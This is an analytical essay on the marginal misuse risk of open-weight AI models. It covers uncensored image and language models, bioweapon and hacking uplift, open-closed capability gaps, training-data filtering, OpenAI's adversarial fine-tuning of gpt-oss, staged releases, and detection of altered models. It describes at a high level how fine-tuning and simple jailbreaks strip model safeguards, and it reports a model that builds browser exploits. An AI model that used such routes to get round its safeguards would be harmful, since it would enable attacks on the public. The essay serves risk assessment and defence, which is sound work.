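Comparing a model only with its latest predecessor can hide how much easier abuse has become over several releases. If each of ten releases made abuse 10% easier than the one before, every one of them could pass as a minor change, yet together they would make it about 2.6 times as easy (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). An assessor should also compare the model with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do before any open model of its kind came out.

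### Demand, feedback and skill

Many people want sexual images, and anyone can see at once whether an image has worked. A user who dislikes a picture can change the prompt and try again a minute later. This quick feedback also made the forums useful, because a member could post a failed face swap and others could see what was wrong with it.

Someone trying to make a biological weapon gets much less of this kind of help from online communities. A model's answer may look convincing but be wrong, and checking it takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Few people want to make such a weapon, and those who do can't safely post their failures for strangers to correct.

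These differences should slow the spread of such abilities, but they don't settle whether a release is safe, because one success could be so much worse. If the number of people who try stays the same, the expected extra harm is roughly

N × Δp × h

where N is the number of people who try, Δp is how much the model raises each one's chance of success, and h is the harm from one success. Suppose 100 people try and a model raises each one's chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected number of successes goes up by only 0.009. If a success would kill 100,000 people, that is still 900 expected deaths. These figures are invented and nobody knows the real ones, so people who agree about everything that happened on Civitai can still disagree about releasing a model that knows a lot of biology.

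Removing a model's refusals also doesn't add knowledge, so an uncensored model that contains little information about viruses will answer questions about them, but poorly. This is reassuring only while downloadable models lack such knowledge, and newer models generally contain more knowledge than older ones.

Hobbyists' preference for small models is another limit. About 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs linked to removing safeguards were for models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which run well on home computers. By contrast, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). Even at 4 bits per weight, the model would take up 160 GB.

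But people can rent computing power cheaply. AISI estimates that one long attempt at breaking into a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, the previous version, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. A closed model cost about $85. A company that rents out an open model can watch for abuse and cut off a customer, but the customer can rent the same model from another company.

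### Hacking as an intermediate case

Hacking resembles image-making more than biology does, because a model can test its own code by running it, without a laboratory. The attacker still needs targets and a way to reach them.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI showed that an open model, GLM-5.3, could use published security fixes to build working attacks on the Firefox browser (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). The model studied fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet delivered to users, worked out the flaws they corrected, and built attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fixes show where to look. But many people who could never have done this skilled work themselves can afford $1,000.

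Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable hacking model that spring. He expected more attacks but not a new level of danger, and noted that little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) largely defends his earlier view, though he says he is nervous about it. He notes that someone with the Firefox attack would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

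Anthropic's researchers are more worried. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, while also helping defenders. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this comparison. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had already found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

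Defenders also use these models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replied that a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't. Both may be right, since a well-staffed technology company can adopt a new tool much faster than a hospital.

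### How far open models are behind

Closed models usually gain new abilities first, and the delay before an open model matches them gives defenders time to prepare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this delay by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

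Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so figures from launch day make open models look closer than they usually are. Companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average gap at four months in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

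Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) based its October estimate on GLM-5.3. AISI had found that open models were four to seven months behind that summer, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the higher October figure is not evidence that open models fell further behind. AISI's shorter estimate came from 70 separate tasks, and its longer one came from simulated networks, including one with a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. No one was defending the networks, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

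A head start of a few months can help defenders. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But vulnerabilities still have to be fixed after they are found, and less than six months after the model's announcement, Fasano and colleagues were describing an open model with similar abilities.

Hobbyists with ordinary equipment have to wait longer for new abilities. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that trend has held, some abilities that only hosted models had in spring 2026 will be available on home computers by spring 2027.

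### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Filtering the training data may be the safeguard most likely to remain effective after people download a model. Stability AI tried it with Stable Diffusion 2, but only after it had released an unfiltered model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered data. Software searched every training document for terms connected with biological threats and flagged the roughly 8% that contained enough of them to raise concern. For one model, the researchers removed all the flagged documents. For another, a second program checked the flagged documents meant for the last stage of training and kept those it judged harmless. This checking took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

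The researchers measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on biology that could be relevant to weapons. A model could score 46% on the test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing randomly among the four options. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and scored each answer separately so that a model could not compare them.

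The filtered models did no better than chance on the separately scored questions, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

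The filtered models still answered well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage could also just read it, so the model may not add much in that case.

The results are encouraging, but the models were small, had no chatbot training, and had less knowledge than other models of their size. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from making a weapon. Someone with better methods might recover the knowledge faster.

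The 10,000 steps are a small obstacle in themselves, since the attack took about 17 hours on two powerful graphics cards, which would cost roughly $100 to rent at $3 an hour each. The text used in the attack was much harder to get. Experts had compiled it for research, and the collection and related tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that getting good data may be the main barrier for an attacker.

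If so, filtering should work much better for biology than for sexual images. Anyone who wants to teach an image model the sexual content its developer left out can easily find pornography online, as the people who fine-tuned the video model Wan did. But a single person could undo the filtering of biology for everyone else by publishing a good collection of the dangerous data, because later attackers would then need only the $100. Hobbyists already share training data for removing safeguards.

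### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they fine-tuned the model to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. For biology they gave it access to a web browser, and for hacking they trained it on security challenges.

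The altered versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. Gpt-oss might have raised biological capabilities slightly above those of other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is a much better test than asking an unaltered model dangerous questions, because people do alter models. OpenAI also had more expertise and computing power than almost any hobbyist. But it was judging its own product, and it could use only the methods available in 2025. People can keep improving a downloaded model for years, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Marginal risk is also hard to judge by comparison with other open models, because the baseline keeps moving.

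### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also delay releasing the weights and learn from a more limited release first, but early attempts at this with LLaMA and Stable Diffusion ended in leaks.

Moonshot avoided this by offering Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October 2026 and promising the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). During those 12 days it could watch how people used the model and still change its mind. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) adds that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. It is unclear how long that reduction will last. If Moonshot made it after the main training, someone may be able to reverse it with fine-tuning, as O'Brien and colleagues found with similar methods.

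Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it. The company also screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks, according to the journalists Baptista and Chen (2026). Critics told them that such measures are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model. Z.ai answered broader criticism by saying that small security teams and open-source developers need good defensive tools as much as large companies do.

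Two weeks is enough to find an obvious fault and perhaps to cancel a release, but it gives the rest of the world little time to prepare, given that Firefox users were exposed even after the fixes existed. A longer hosted stage would help more, but an open developer loses some of its advantage over closed rivals with each extra month.

### Detecting altered models and duties on hubs

After a release, model hubs are the main place to limit the spread of harmful variants. Hubs could have found the copies of Civitai's deleted adapters by comparing file hashes, but this works poorly for uncensored language models because people usually quantise the copies, which changes their hashes.

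Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, looked for signs of alteration inside the model instead. The method compares the numbers a model computes while processing pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. In a model with safety training, the two kinds usually produce clearly different numbers:

separation = (average for harmful − average for harmless) / typical spread

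Removing the safeguards often shrinks this separation. In other cases it changes the direction of the separation, and a tool can detect that change only by comparing the model with a clean original.

The basic check took 10 to 40 seconds per model and correctly classified 10 of 14 models, or 71%. With so few models, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 88%. Neither check could detect one altered model, whose internal numbers looked almost normal although it complied with 97% of harmful requests. The tool also flagged an unaltered Mistral model. That model complied with 95% of the requests, so the warning was useful as a sign of weak safeguards, though not of tampering.

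On this evidence, a hub couldn't rely on the tool to remove models automatically. If it scanned two million models, about 12,000 of them uncensored, and the tool classified 71% of each kind correctly, the hub would find about 8,500 uncensored models and wrongly flag more than half a million others. The tool is more useful to a company that wants to check one model before installing it.

Simple searches may do more, since many makers say in a model's name or description that it is uncensored. If a hub removed the models it found this way, casual users would have a harder time finding them. But people would disguise the rest, as the archivists of Civitai's models did, and copies would survive on other hubs that no single company controls.

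Novelists and security researchers also use uncensored models, so it is less clear that a hub should remove them all. A legal duty would better suit models of real people, because each depicts an identifiable person who can object, and a hub could ask uploaders for proof of consent. Current rules mostly let hubs decide how to handle these models. The UK's new offences target tools for making child abuse images and for undressing people, and the US Take It Down Act covers images rather than models. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of the most capable models reportedly did not cover open models as of August 2026.
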